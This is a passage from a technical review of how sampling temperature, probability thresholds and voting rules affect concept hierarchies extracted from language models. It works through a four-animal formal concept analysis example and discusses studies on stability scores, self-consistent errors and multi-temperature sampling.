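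*A RAG Approach for Generating Competency Questions in Ontology Engineering* (2024) found no significant effect of temperature on a related task, writing the questions that a planned ontology should be able to answer. Output consistency showed no clear pattern either. The test covered two subjects and produced no hierarchy, so it adds only a little evidence that temperature is unimportant.

Most other work on building hierarchies does not vary temperature. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025), a benchmark that includes subclass links, sets T = 0.2 for every model to make the output more consistent. *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) examines repeated runs in which AI agents organised customer feedback into categories. The runs varied most in how the categories related to the whole body of feedback. General-purpose quality scores did not detect this variation, so a comparison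 of temperatures that used only such scores could miss it too.

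## How can a real category be told from one produced by sampling noise?

A spurious category can come from sampling noise, when a random draw differs from the model's usual answer, or from a stable error, when the usual answer is wrong. Repeating the extraction can expose sampling noise but not stable errors. Scores computed from a single table are less reliable than repetition, even for detecting sampling noise.

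### Scores from a single table

The best-known score is stability, the share of subsets of a concept's extent that have the same intent as the whole extent:

Stab(A, B) = |{C ⊆ A : C′ = B}| / 2^|A|

This is the chance that the intent stays the same if each object in the extent is deleted with probability one half. Robustness generalises it by keeping each object with probability α:

Rob(A, B, α) = Σ α^|C| (1 − α)^(|A| − |C|)

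where the sum runs over the same subsets C. At α = 1/2 the two scores are equal, as Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2016), in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts*, prove.

Separation, which comes from Klimushkin and Obiedkov (2010), in *Approaches to the selection of relevant concepts*, measures how far a category stands out from its surroundings. It divides the number of filled cells inside the concept by the number of filled cells in all of its rows and columns:

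Sep(A, B) = |A||B| / (Σ(g∈A) |g′| + Σ(m∈B) |m′| − |A||B|)

Here |g′| is the number of attributes that object g has, and |m′| is the number of objects that have attribute m.

The false fill "bat swims" adds two spurious categories to the four-animal hierarchy. Leaving out the concepts at the very top and bottom, the scores are:

| Category | Status | Stability | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | real | 0.50 | 0.43 |
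| penguin | real | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| lays eggs and swims | real | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| feathers and lays eggs | real | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| flies | real | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| lays eggs | real | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| flies and swims (the bat) | spurious | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| swims | spurious | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Both scores rank the spurious category "swims" above the real category "lays eggs". The swimmers are the penguin, the bat and the trout. Three of the eight subsets of these animals share swimming and nothing else: penguin and bat, bat and trout, and all three. The stability of "swims" is therefore 3/8. The egg-layers are the sparrow, the penguin and the trout. Only two of their subsets share egg-laying and nothing else, sparrow and trout and the full set, which gives "lays eggs" a stability of 2/8.

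Changing α does not help. The robustness of "swims" is 2α² − α³ and that of "lays eggs" is α², so the spurious category scores higher for every α between 0 and 1.

Stability and robustness give this result because they measure whether a category survives when objects are removed, not when cells are flipped. "Lays eggs" survives only if both the sparrow and the trout stay in the table, while "swims" survives only if the bat and at least one of the other two stay. Neither fact shows whether bats swim. Correcting the bat's "swims" cell would remove the "swims" category from the hierarchy and leave "lays eggs" unchanged.

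### How well the scores filter noise

Kuznetsov and Makhalova tested many such scores on five tables. Three had 300 objects and 6 attributes, one had 400 objects and 4 attributes, and one, taken from a standard mushroom dataset, had 500 objects and 14 attributes. They flipped each cell with a set probability, computed the lattice of each noisy table, and checked how well each score picked out the original concepts.

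They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen original concept scores higher than a randomly chosen spurious one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the four-animal example, the AUC is 0.38 for stability and 0.50 for separation.

The scores did better on the larger tables. Robustness gave the most consistent results, at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Fast estimates of stability, which avoid counting every subset, had AUCs above 0.7. Separation and category feature collocation were among the best scores on some tables but not on others. Category feature collocation, which rewards categories whose members share attributes that few other objects have, had AUCs ranging from 0.67 to 0.95 across tables. Scores based on how similar the members are to one another did little better than guessing.

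Kuznetsov and Makhalova found that the success of most scores depended more on the structure of the lattice than on the noise rate. A researcher therefore can't assume that a score that worked on one subject will work on another, even at the same temperature. An AUC of 0.7 also means that a spurious concept scores higher than a real one in three comparisons out of ten, and in a noisy lattice spurious concepts may greatly outnumber real ones.

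The experiment also gave every cell the same chance of flipping, but temperature does not flip all cells equally often. The AUCs might be different for noise that mainly affects cells with small margins.

The size of the tables helps to explain why stability did better there than with four animals. Buzmakov, Egho and colleagues (2015), in *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures*, give an upper limit:

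Stab(A, B) ≤ 1 − 2^(−k)

where k is the number of objects that the concept has but its largest direct subcategory lacks. "Swims" has only one more member than "lays eggs and swims", so its stability can't exceed 0.5. In a large table, a real category may have dozens of members more than any of its subcategories, and its stability can be close to 1. A cut-off between these values would remove categories created by a single false fill.

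Stability distinguishes real categories from spurious ones only while false fills are rare, because enough independent errors can make a spurious category look very well supported. Suppose a table has 100 egg-laying swimmers and 100 kinds of bat, and every "swims" cell for a bat has a margin of −2. At T = 0.5, about two bats will be wrongly recorded as swimmers, giving "swims" a stability of about 0.75. At T = 1, about twelve will be, and the stability rises to about 0.9998.

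A strict cut-off also removes real categories that are small. A category with one member usually has a stability of exactly 0.5, because its only subsets are itself and the empty set. Buzmakov, Egho and colleagues accept that unstable concepts can hold important information. They also consider the separation score less reliable in noisy data, while Kuznetsov and Makhalova list it among the most suitable scores. Both could be right, since the score's performance varied so much between tables.

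### Comparison with random tables

A researcher can check whether the whole table has more structure than chance would produce, instead of scoring single categories. In *Experimental Study of Concise Representations of Concepts and Dependencies*, Buzmakov, Dudyrev and colleagues (2022) compared four small real tables with 100 random versions of each. One randomization method kept only the total number of filled cells. Another shuffled each column separately, so every attribute kept the same number of objects.

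In three of the four cases, the random tables had clearly more concepts than the real one, because real attributes tend to go together, which limits how many combinations occur. The researchers could not tell the fourth table, a small one called "Live in water", from the random ones. They suggest that it either lacks deep dependencies or is too small for shuffling to change much.

The four-animal table is also too small. There are 864 ways to shuffle its columns, and the resulting tables have 7.1 concepts on average, compared with eight in the real table. Of the shuffled tables, 44 per cent have fewer concepts than the real one, 25 per cent the same number and 31 per cent more, so the real table's count is typical of a random table even though every cell is correct.

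For an extracted table, shuffling the cells within each column is usually a fairer comparison than scattering the filled cells over the whole table. If a model answers "yes" to nearly every question about one attribute, that column will be almost full. Scattering would remove this imbalance, so the extracted table could look structured only because some columns are fuller than others. Ecologists and network researchers call such a random comparison a null model. *Formal Context Generation using Dirichlet Distributions* (2018) proposes using null models for formal contexts too, but warns that there has been too little research on how to generate suitable random tables.

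The same idea can give one category a score, which is the chance that its intent would appear in a random table whose columns are as full as the real ones. After the false fill "bat swims", this chance is 43 per cent for both "swims" and "lays eggs", because each attribute now belongs to three animals and the other columns are equally full in both cases. The score therefore cannot separate the real category from the spurious one.

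Comparison with random tables is more useful for detecting that a temperature was far too high, since the extracted table then approaches a random one. It doesn't detect stable errors, which can make a table look more regular. For example, wrongly filling in "penguin flies" leaves fewer categories and makes flying a property of every feathered animal in the table, and the test counts that kind of dependency as a sign of real structure.

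### Recurrence across repeated extractions

A more direct test for sampling noise is to extract the table many times and count how often each category appears. The survival formula gives the expected frequencies. Suppose again that T = 1 and that every correct answer in the four-animal table has a margin of 2 in its favour. "Lays eggs" then appears in 49 per cent of the tables and "swims" in 7 per cent. If the researcher extracts 20 tables and keeps the categories that appear in at least five, "lays eggs" has a 99 per cent chance of being kept and "swims" about 1 per cent. This test therefore separates the two categories, which ranking by stability put in the wrong order.

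Seeing a category only once or twice in 20 tables is little evidence that it is real, since even "swims" has a 78 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

The result is very different if the model usually gives the wrong answer about the bat. The table below changes only that cell, from a margin of −2 to 2.

| Share of tables with the category, T = 1 | Model usually answers "no" for "bat swims" | Model usually answers "yes" |
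|---|---|---|
| lays eggs (real) | 49% | 49% |
| swims (spurious) | 7% | 53% |

The spurious category now recurs more often than the real one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises its share to 91 per cent, and greedy decoding produces it every time. A category that recurs is typical of the model's answers at a given temperature, but it may still be wrong.

A category that rarely appears can still be real. If the model gives the wrong answer for "trout lays eggs" a higher probability than the right one, with a margin of −1, the real category "lays eggs and swims" can appear in at most 27 per cent of tables at T = 1. Greedy decoding would never produce it. Stricter thresholds removed a real breed of show goat from Funk and colleagues' goat hierarchy, as well as a false category. In Giordano and Razniewski's extractions, lesser-known entities recurred less often than famous ones, so a cut-off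 on recurrence may remove obscure categories along with false ones.

Requiring an exact match also excludes many large categories, such as the earlier one with ten objects and five attributes. At T = 0.5, at least nine of the ten objects have all five attributes 79 per cent of the time, about twice as often as all ten do. Counting near matches would therefore keep many large categories, but it would also merge some distinct ones, since two categories can differ by only one bird.

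### Questions about new objects

A researcher can also check whether a category's intent reappears in a table of different objects. In the four-animal example, the bat's false fill creates the intent "flies and swims". Suppose the researcher then asks about ducks, diving beetles and other animals, but not bats. Nearly all of those that fly and swim also lay eggs, so "flies and swims" on its own is unlikely to reappear as an intent, and the researcher would be right to doubt the category.

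Testing with new animals would probably not cast doubt on the category "swims". If the new animals include a dolphin, which swims but does not lay eggs, correct answers will produce a category defined by swimming alone. That category is real in the wider animal kingdom, although the bat still doesn't belong in it. New objects can test a category's intent (its defining attributes), but they can't show whether the original objects are in the right categories.

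Ibrahim, Missaoui and Vaillancourt (2021), in *Detecting Important Patterns Using Conceptual Relevance Interestingness Measure*, used a related method to evaluate scores such as stability. They split the objects of each table into two groups, computed a lattice for each group, and compared the scores of concepts that had the same intent in both. Their counts also show how often an intent appears in both groups:

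| Table | Objects | Attributes | Concepts in the full table | Intents found in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated coin tosses | 793 | 10 | 913 | 645 (71%) |
| Another random model | 2,000 | 15 | 18,166 | 2,903 (16%) |
| Symptoms for medical diagnosis | 120 | 17 | 88 | 81 (92%) |
| Job skills | 1,269 | 34 | 4,847 | 1,473 (30%) |
| Official languages | 316 | 169 | 188 | 22 (12%) |
| Associations among dolphins | 62 | 62 | 282 | 16 (6%) |

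In the coin-toss table, 71 per cent of the intents appear in both halves, although the table contains no real categories. Emilion and Lévy's result predicts this when each half has hundreds of objects and only ten attributes. In the dolphin table, only 6 per cent of the intents appear in both halves, although it records observed associations between animals. These percentages mean little without a comparison to random tables of the same shape.

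A real category can also be missing because its members are uncommon. If 1 per cent of animals belong to a category, a random selection of 100 new animals has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them.

### Errors that every run repeats

All of these tests can miss an error that the model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in answers to trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 replies at T = 0.5 to each question that a model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 replies had the same meaning as the greedy answer.

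They then tested semantic entropy, a method that treats disagreement between sampled replies as a sign of error. On errors that varied between samples, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. On self-consistent errors, it was between 0.36 and 0.54, about the same as guessing or worse. This follows largely from the definition, because when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, its replies agree at least as well as they do for a correct answer.

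Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, which vary between samples, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, which recur across samples. If newer models follow the same pattern, sampling noise will cause a smaller share of the false cells in extracted tables, and tests based on recurrence will catch fewer of them.

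Whether an error looks stable depends partly on the temperature. Suppose a yes/no cell has a margin of 2 in favour of the wrong answer. The chance that 15 replies all give that answer is 76 per cent at T = 0.5, 15 per cent at T = 1 and 1 per cent at T = 2. But a higher temperature makes correct answers with the same margin just as inconsistent, so disagreement among replies alone doesn't show which cells to correct.

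A second model is more informative. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve a small classifier trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity, by adding information from a second model reading the same answer. When the classifier was trained and tested on the same set of questions, this raised its AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

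Models' errors may overlap more on yes/no cells than on open questions. An open question has many possible wrong answers, but two models that are both wrong about whether bats swim must give the same answer. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right for a yes/no cell than for an open question. If the models disagree about a cell, the researcher can check a reference work to find out which one is right.

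## Can the hierarchy be read from the model's probabilities, without sampling?

The hierarchy can be read from the model's probabilities if the researcher has access to them. This involves no random sampling, so repeated extractions give almost the same table. But the researcher has to choose a threshold for filling cells, and under some methods the temperature still affects which cells pass it. Stable errors also remain, because the model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

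### Filling blanks in sentences

Xiong and Staab used masked language models, which learn to predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. Most of their tests used versions of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Their method has five steps:

1. Write a sentence pattern with two blanks, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___".
2. Put an object in the first blank and read the probability of each attribute in the second.
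3. Repeat this with other wordings, and take either the average or the highest probability for each cell.
4. Take the logarithms and rescale them so that the lowest value in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
5. Fill every cell whose rescaled value is above a threshold.

If p(g, m) is the pooled probability for object g and attribute m, the rescaled value is

s(g, m) = (ln p(g, m) − min) / (max − min)

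where min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms in the whole table.

The method needs few prompts because the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at once. For a table of 165 regions and 45 official languages, three patterns require 495 prompts to cover all 7,425 cells. Each extraction took at most a minute.

The word in the blank has to be a single token. For longer attributes, such as "live on land", the researcher can include the attribute in the sentence and read the probability of each animal instead. That probability may partly reflect how common the animal's name is, so "dog" could be more probable than "aardvark" for nearly every behaviour.

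The researcher also needs a list of objects and attributes first. Xiong and Staab propose generating one by drawing objects and attributes in turn from the model. This would bring sampling back, so temperature would affect the rows and columns of the table.

### How well it worked

Xiong and Staab tested whether the probabilities can be used to assign objects to the right categories. An object belongs to a category if it has all of the category's attributes. Their baseline measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the object and the attribute. The table gives each method's highest F1 across models.

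| | Objects | Attributes | Cells filled in the reference | Baseline F1 | Method F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and official languages | 165 | 45 | 2.6% | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Animals and behaviours | 354 | 25 | 40.3% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Diseases and symptoms | 122 | 33 | 6.8% | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The gains are clear for regions and diseases. For animals, the baseline was much weaker with the ordinary versions of BERT but did almost as well with BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text. The paper's claim that every variant beat the baseline is therefore not quite right.

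Scores depended heavily on the model's training text. On diseases, the ordinary BERT models scored 0.1 or less, while BioBERT reached 0.61. The pooling step could matter as much. With the smallest BERT, the F1 for regions was 0.25 when Xiong and Staab averaged the probabilities over the patterns and 0.70 when they took the highest.

One category in the lattice for regions consists of places where people speak both German and French, such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. It has no common name, and nobody gave it to the model as a category. The main results don't count spurious or hidden concepts, so they don't measure how close the whole lattice came to the reference. An F1 of 0.7 for membership is compatible with many of both.

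### Looking inside the model

A later paper by Xiong, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, looks for the table in a model's internal vectors. It tests Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which write text from left to right.

The hypothesis is that each attribute corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. To find the direction for "can fly", the researcher computes the one that best separates the vectors of animals that fly from those of animals that don't. A cut-off lies halfway between the two groups' average positions along this direction, and an animal whose vector falls on the flying side of the cut-off gets the attribute. A category is the region where vectors pass the cut-offs for all of its attributes, so adding an attribute makes the region smaller.

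Xiong tested this on five subjects from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by "is a" links. The largest tables had over 7,000 objects and at least 100 attributes. The F1 for table cells was 0.78 to 0.83 for animals, plants and food, and 0.70 to 0.75 for events and cognition. Random directions scored about 0.5. The vectors also predicted many of WordNet's "is a" links, with an F1 of 0.77 for animals in Llama. The method usually beat a simpler one based on average vectors, but for plants in Mistral it scored 0.57 and the simpler method scored 0.61.

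These results show that the vectors contain much of the information in such a table. But the directions come from objects with known attributes, so the results don't show that a researcher could extract the table without already having one. The vectors have 3,000 to 4,000 dimensions and there were only 1,009 events, so a direction can separate almost any two groups it was fitted to. The directions therefore need to be tested on objects that weren't used to fit them. The paper mentions a training set but doesn't describe the split.

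GPT-4o chose the attributes for the reference tables and filled in the cells, and the paper doesn't give the temperature used. The F1 therefore partly measures whether a small model's vectors agree with one set of GPT-4o's answers, which may include sampling noise.

Some of the examples fit the theory poorly. For instance, the largest category below both horse and zebra should contain only animals that are both, but its highest-ranked words included "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. The ranking looks more like a measure of similarity to horses than the result of an exact lattice operation.

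### Does the temperature cancel?

For yes/no questions, the temperature drops out if the threshold is one half, because the table is then the greedy one at every temperature. For any other threshold c, a cell with margin d is filled when

d > T × ln(c / (1 − c))

With c = 0.9, the margin has to exceed 2.2 at T = 1 and 4.4 at T = 2. A researcher can avoid this dependence on temperature by setting the threshold on the margin. They can also use the margins to calculate the chance that each cell is filled at any temperature, and then use the survival formula to calculate the expected frequency of each category without sampling.

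The formula in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* has the same property. The internal vectors don't depend on the temperature, but the paper converts each distance from the cut-off into a probability using a "sharpness" setting, which acts like 1/T. The paper notes that the result is a lattice or not regardless of the sharpness. However, the sharpness affects which lattice results, unless the required probability is one half.

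Xiong and Staab's method is different because the attributes compete with every other word that could fill the blank. Let z(g, m) be the model's score for attribute m after object g. At temperature T,

ln p(g, m) = z(g, m) / T − ln Z(g, T)

where Z(g, T) is the sum of exp(z(g, v) / T) over all tokens v in the vocabulary. If Z were the same for every object, subtracting the minimum would remove it, and dividing by the range would remove T. But Z differs between objects. It grows faster with temperature for an object whose sentence has many plausible endings.

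A table with two animals is enough to show the effect. Suppose that at T = 1 the sparrow's blank is "fly" with probability 0.81 and "swim" with 0.01, and that two other words have 0.09 each. The penguin's blank is "fly" with probability 0.04 and "swim" with 0.16, and 80 other words have 0.01 each. The rescaled values are:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow, "fly" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
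| sparrow, "swim" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| penguin, "fly" | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| penguin, "swim" | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the table is correct at T = 1, but it wrongly marks the penguin as flying at T = 0.5 and as not swimming at T = 2. The table has two concepts at T = 0.5, four at T = 1 and three at T = 2, even though nothing was sampled. A different threshold can't correct the table at T = 2, because any threshold low enough to mark the penguin as swimming also marks the sparrow as swimming.

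With only one pattern, temperature never changes the order of the attributes within an object's row, so rescaling each row separately would cancel T exactly. But every row would then contain a 0 and a 1, so every object would have at least one attribute and lack at least one. With several patterns, averaging the probabilities can change the order even within a row.

In practice there is little reason to use a temperature other than T = 1 here, since the model learned to produce the probabilities at that temperature. The example matters mainly for comparing tables, because a threshold that worked at one temperature may not work at another.

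### What a range of thresholds shows

Once the temperature is fixed, the threshold determines how many of the table's cells are filled. Xiong and Staab got their best results at about 0.6, and higher values worked almost as well. But finding the best value requires a reference table, and a researcher who already has one for the whole subject doesn't need to extract one from the model.

A fixed threshold also makes the cells depend on one another. Suppose we add a trout to the example at T = 1 and its probability for "fly" is 0.0001. This becomes the new minimum, and all the other values rise. The penguin's value for "fly" goes from 0.32 to 0.67 and the sparrow's value for "swim" from 0 to 0.51, so both cells are now filled. With separate yes/no questions, adding a trout would not change the birds' cells.

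The researcher can try every threshold instead of choosing one. This needs no further prompts, whereas sampling at a new temperature means asking all the questions again. Raising the threshold can only empty cells, so every cell filled at one threshold is also filled at all lower ones. The number of categories can still go up or down, as the flips in the four-animal table showed.

Each category exists over one unbroken range of thresholds. Suppose the rescaled values for the four animals are:

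| | feathers | flies | lays eggs | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| penguin | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| bat | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| trout | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The category of feathered egg-layers disappears when the threshold reaches 0.70, because the penguin then no longer lays eggs. It also disappears below 0.35, where the penguin counts as a flier and the two birds share a third attribute. The ranges for four categories are:

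| Category | Status | Range of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| lays eggs (sparrow, penguin, trout) | real | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| feathers, lays eggs (sparrow, penguin) | real | 0.35 to 0.70 |
| feathers, flies, lays eggs (sparrow, penguin) | spurious | 0.10 to 0.35 |
| swims (penguin, bat, trout) | spurious | 0.15 to 0.20 |

A wide range means the category doesn't depend much on the choice of threshold, but the category may still be spurious. If the model wrongly gave "penguin flies" a value of 0.65, the spurious category of feathered, flying egg-layers would last from 0.10 to 0.65, and the real category of feathered egg-layers only from 0.65 to 0.70.

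### Reasoning and long attribute names

Reading probabilities works best when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the final probability of "yes" applies only to the reasoning it wrote. In the earlier example with two paths, that probability is 0.55 on the greedy path but 0.35 over both paths at T = 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would fill the cell only in the first case. Real models have too many possible paths to add up, so the researcher has to sample some of them, and temperature affects the result again.

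Comparing probabilities also puts long attribute names at a disadvantage, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "swim" has a probability of 0.2 and each of the three words in "live on land" has 0.5, the longer phrase has a probability of only 0.125. A yes/no question avoids this because the answer is short however long the attribute's name is.

For models that generate text from left to right, the blank must also come at the end of the sentence, as in "The official language of France is ___". Xiong and Staab note that some subjects may not have a natural pattern of this kind.

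### Which models allow it

The companies behind several leading models no longer let users read token probabilities or set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top-p and returns no token probabilities. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI asks developers to remove these settings for other GPT-6 models too, unless reasoning is switched off. Developers can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so these three appear to be the GPT-6 models that a researcher could use. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, mentions neither temperature nor probabilities.

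Where OpenAI returns probabilities, it gives them for at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position. This is usually enough for "yes" and "no", but not for Xiong and Staab's method, which needs a probability for all 45 languages, including the unlikely ones.

Anthropic has also restricted temperature. According to its *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any value other than the default, as did Opus 4.7. AWS's *Request and Response* lists a range of 0 to 1 for earlier Claude models, with a default of 1. If the default hasn't changed, Opus 5's replies are sampled at T = 1, and researchers can't request greedy decoding.

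OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it without returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Somebody who compared ten temperatures this way would find no effect, because all ten runs would have used the same setting. One check is to repeat a request such as "Name any animal" many times at T = 0 and at T = 1. If the answers vary just as much at T = 0, the service is probably ignoring the temperature.

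None of these restrictions apply to models with public weights, such as Llama and Gemma, which researchers can run on their own computers. These are also the only models whose internal vectors outsiders can normally read.

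## Should answers be taken at one temperature or combined across several?

One temperature is enough if the model answers each yes/no question in one token, because combining several doesn't change the majority answer for any cell. Combining temperatures can change the table when the model reasons before answering or writes lists. But it helped most in experiments that had a way to recognise a correct answer, which a researcher extracting a hierarchy usually lacks.

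### Four ways to collect the answers

A single greedy pass needs the fewest questions, one per cell. For one-token answers, it also gives the table that a majority vote would only approximate. However, it doesn't show which cells were close calls.

Many draws at T = 1 do show this. The model learned its probabilities at that temperature, so the share of "yes" replies (the yes-rate) estimates the model's own probability for the cell. But taking 25 draws for each of the 19,520 cells in Yang and Lee's largest test would require 488,000 questions.

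A different fixed temperature may suit some purposes better. Repeated draws agree sooner at a lower temperature, and rarely mentioned attributes appear more often at a higher one.

Sampling answers at several temperatures reduces the risk of relying on a poorly chosen one. This makes most sense when the best temperature is unknown or differs from question to question.

### What each combining rule lets through

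Combining several draws into one table requires a rule. The union fills a cell if any draw fills it, and the intersection fills it only if every draw does. A majority vote fills a cell if more than half of the draws do, and an at-least-k rule fills it if at least k do. A graded table instead records the fraction of yes answers for each cell.

If each of n independent draws fills a cell with chance p, the chance that at least k of them do is

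P(at least k) = Σⱼ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where j runs from k to n. For 20 draws, the chances of filling the cell are:

| Chance per draw | Union | At least 5 | Majority (at least 11) | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.30 | over 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 0.60 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.76 | under 0.01 |
| 0.90 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.12 |

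A false attribute that appears in 10 per cent of lists will therefore probably enter the union. Requiring five mentions nearly always keeps it out, while a true attribute that appears in 30 per cent of lists still gets in about three times in four. But the required number of mentions, k, has to grow with the number of draws. The same false attribute gets at least three mentions in 7 per cent of batches of 10 lists, and in 59 per cent of batches of 30.

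The union and the intersection are poor rules for combining answers to yes/no questions. If every correct answer has a margin of 2 over the wrong one, a union of 20 draws at T = 1 fills 92 per cent of the cells that should be blank, and an intersection of the same draws blanks 92 per cent of the cells that should be filled. Intersecting just three runs removed about 60 per cent of the entities in Giordano and Razniewski's extraction.

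A majority vote is safer, but it needs many draws in cells where the two leading answers are close. If the model gives an answer 60 per cent of the time, a vote over 25 draws has about a 0.85 chance of returning it. Raising that chance to 0.95 takes about 65 draws, or about 270 if the model gives the answer only 55 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a general bound with the same pattern, in which halving the gap between the two leading answers quadruples the number of draws needed.

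The result also depends on whether the researcher votes on cells or on finished categories. In the four-animal table with margins of 2, the category of feathered egg-layers appears in only 43 per cent of the tables sampled at T = 1, so a majority vote over many lattices would probably drop it. If the researcher instead takes the majority of five draws for each cell and then computes one lattice, the category appears 91 per cent of the time, and the chance that the whole table is correct rises from 13 to 80 per cent. Voting on cells also always produces a lattice, while the categories that appear in most of the sampled lattices may not form one.

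Experiments on other tasks show that a stricter rule can lower recall more than it raises precision. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models judged 1,000 proofs. Requiring all three to pass a proof, instead of a majority, raised precision by 11 points and lowered recall by 13.5. The trade-off was worse in *UQ* (2025), where models judged proposed answers to exam questions with known correct answers. Moving from majority to unanimous votes raised precision by 2 to 6 points but could lower recall by 20 to 40. It is therefore worth measuring the trade-off on some cells with known answers before choosing a strict rule.

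### Pooling temperatures for one-token answers

Since changing the temperature never moves a cell's chance of "yes" across one half, combining answers from several temperatures can't change the majority answer. For a cell with a margin of 2, pooling equal numbers of draws at T = 0.5, 1 and 2 gives "yes" 86 per cent of the time. The researcher still needs enough draws and has to discard unreadable replies.

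Changing the wording of the question can change the sign of a margin, and therefore the majority answer, which changing the temperature cannot do. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) combines the outputs of a strict, a relaxed and a balanced prompt, and keeps the facts that appear in a majority of them.

Estimating margins doesn't require pooling either, because the log-odds of the yes-rate at any one known temperature, multiplied by that temperature, give the margin d. With 100 draws at T = 1, this estimates a margin of 2 with a standard error of about 0.3. The estimate is most precise when T is about |d| / 2.4, so T = 1 works well for moderate margins but poorly for very wide ones. For example, 78 per cent of 100-draw batches at T = 1 would contain only "yes" answers if the margin were 6. A second, higher temperature would help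 measure such margins, as long as the replies stay readable. But a margin that wide rarely affects the table at ordinary temperatures, so the extra questions are seldom worth asking.

In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) tested voting on yes/no questions, such as whether two questions have the same meaning. Three small models answered each question five times at T = 0.2, 1 and 2. On the question-matching task, raising the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.2 to 2 lowered the accuracy of single replies but increased the gain from five votes, which went from −0.06 to 2.57 percentage points.

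Liu measures each gain from the accuracy of single replies at the same temperature, so the larger gain at T = 2 doesn't mean that the final answers are better. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model is right more than half the time. For one-token answers, the margin formula implies that this share is the same at every temperature, so voting at T = 2 mainly recovers the accuracy lost by sampling at T = 2.

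Sampling noise can still mislead researchers comparing models. On another task, Phi-4-mini at T = 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at T = 0.2 with one reply, but 1.04 points more accurate with five votes. Liu therefore recommends comparing settings at the number of votes one plans to use.

Liu also gives a way to decide whether voting is worthwhile by asking each question only twice. Going from one vote to three can change average accuracy by at most half the share of questions on which the two replies differ. Qwen2.5 7B at T = 0.2 gave different replies to about 0.6 per cent of the questions in one task, so three votes could change its accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Liu also proves that an even number of votes, with ties broken at random, is no more accurate than the odd number below it, so the twentieth draw does not make a majority vote more accurate.

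### When several temperatures solve more problems

The strongest evidence for combining temperatures comes from difficult problems that need long reasoning. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested four Qwen3 models on mathematics, programming and questions about what characters in a story believe. It used 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with one reply per problem at T = 0 and 1,024 at each other temperature. A problem counted as solved if at least one reply was correct.

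Combining replies from all the temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than taking 1,024 replies at T = 0.6. Easy problems could be solved at every temperature, but results on the hard ones varied by temperature. One problem, about counting the zeros of a function, had 2 correct replies out of 1,024 at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9. This difference could be chance, since even with the same success rate at T = 0.9, about one in seven batches of 1,024 replies would contain no correct ones.

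The scoring rule makes the result hard to apply to a hierarchy. Wu and colleagues had an answer key or an automatic test for every problem, so a problem counted as solved if one reply among thousands was correct. If the model favours the wrong answer for a cell in a yes/no table by a margin of 2, the right answer has a 92 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 draws at T = 1. But the wrong answer will appear too, and nothing in the replies shows which is correct.

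The comparison also gave the combined method about twelve times as many replies. Wu and colleagues answered this objection with a larger run of Qwen3-4B on 30 competition problems, drawing 13,312 replies at a single temperature, T = 0.7. The extra replies reached correct final answers to more problems, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and classed these as lucky guesses. Spreading the replies over several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems, or 6.67 per cent.

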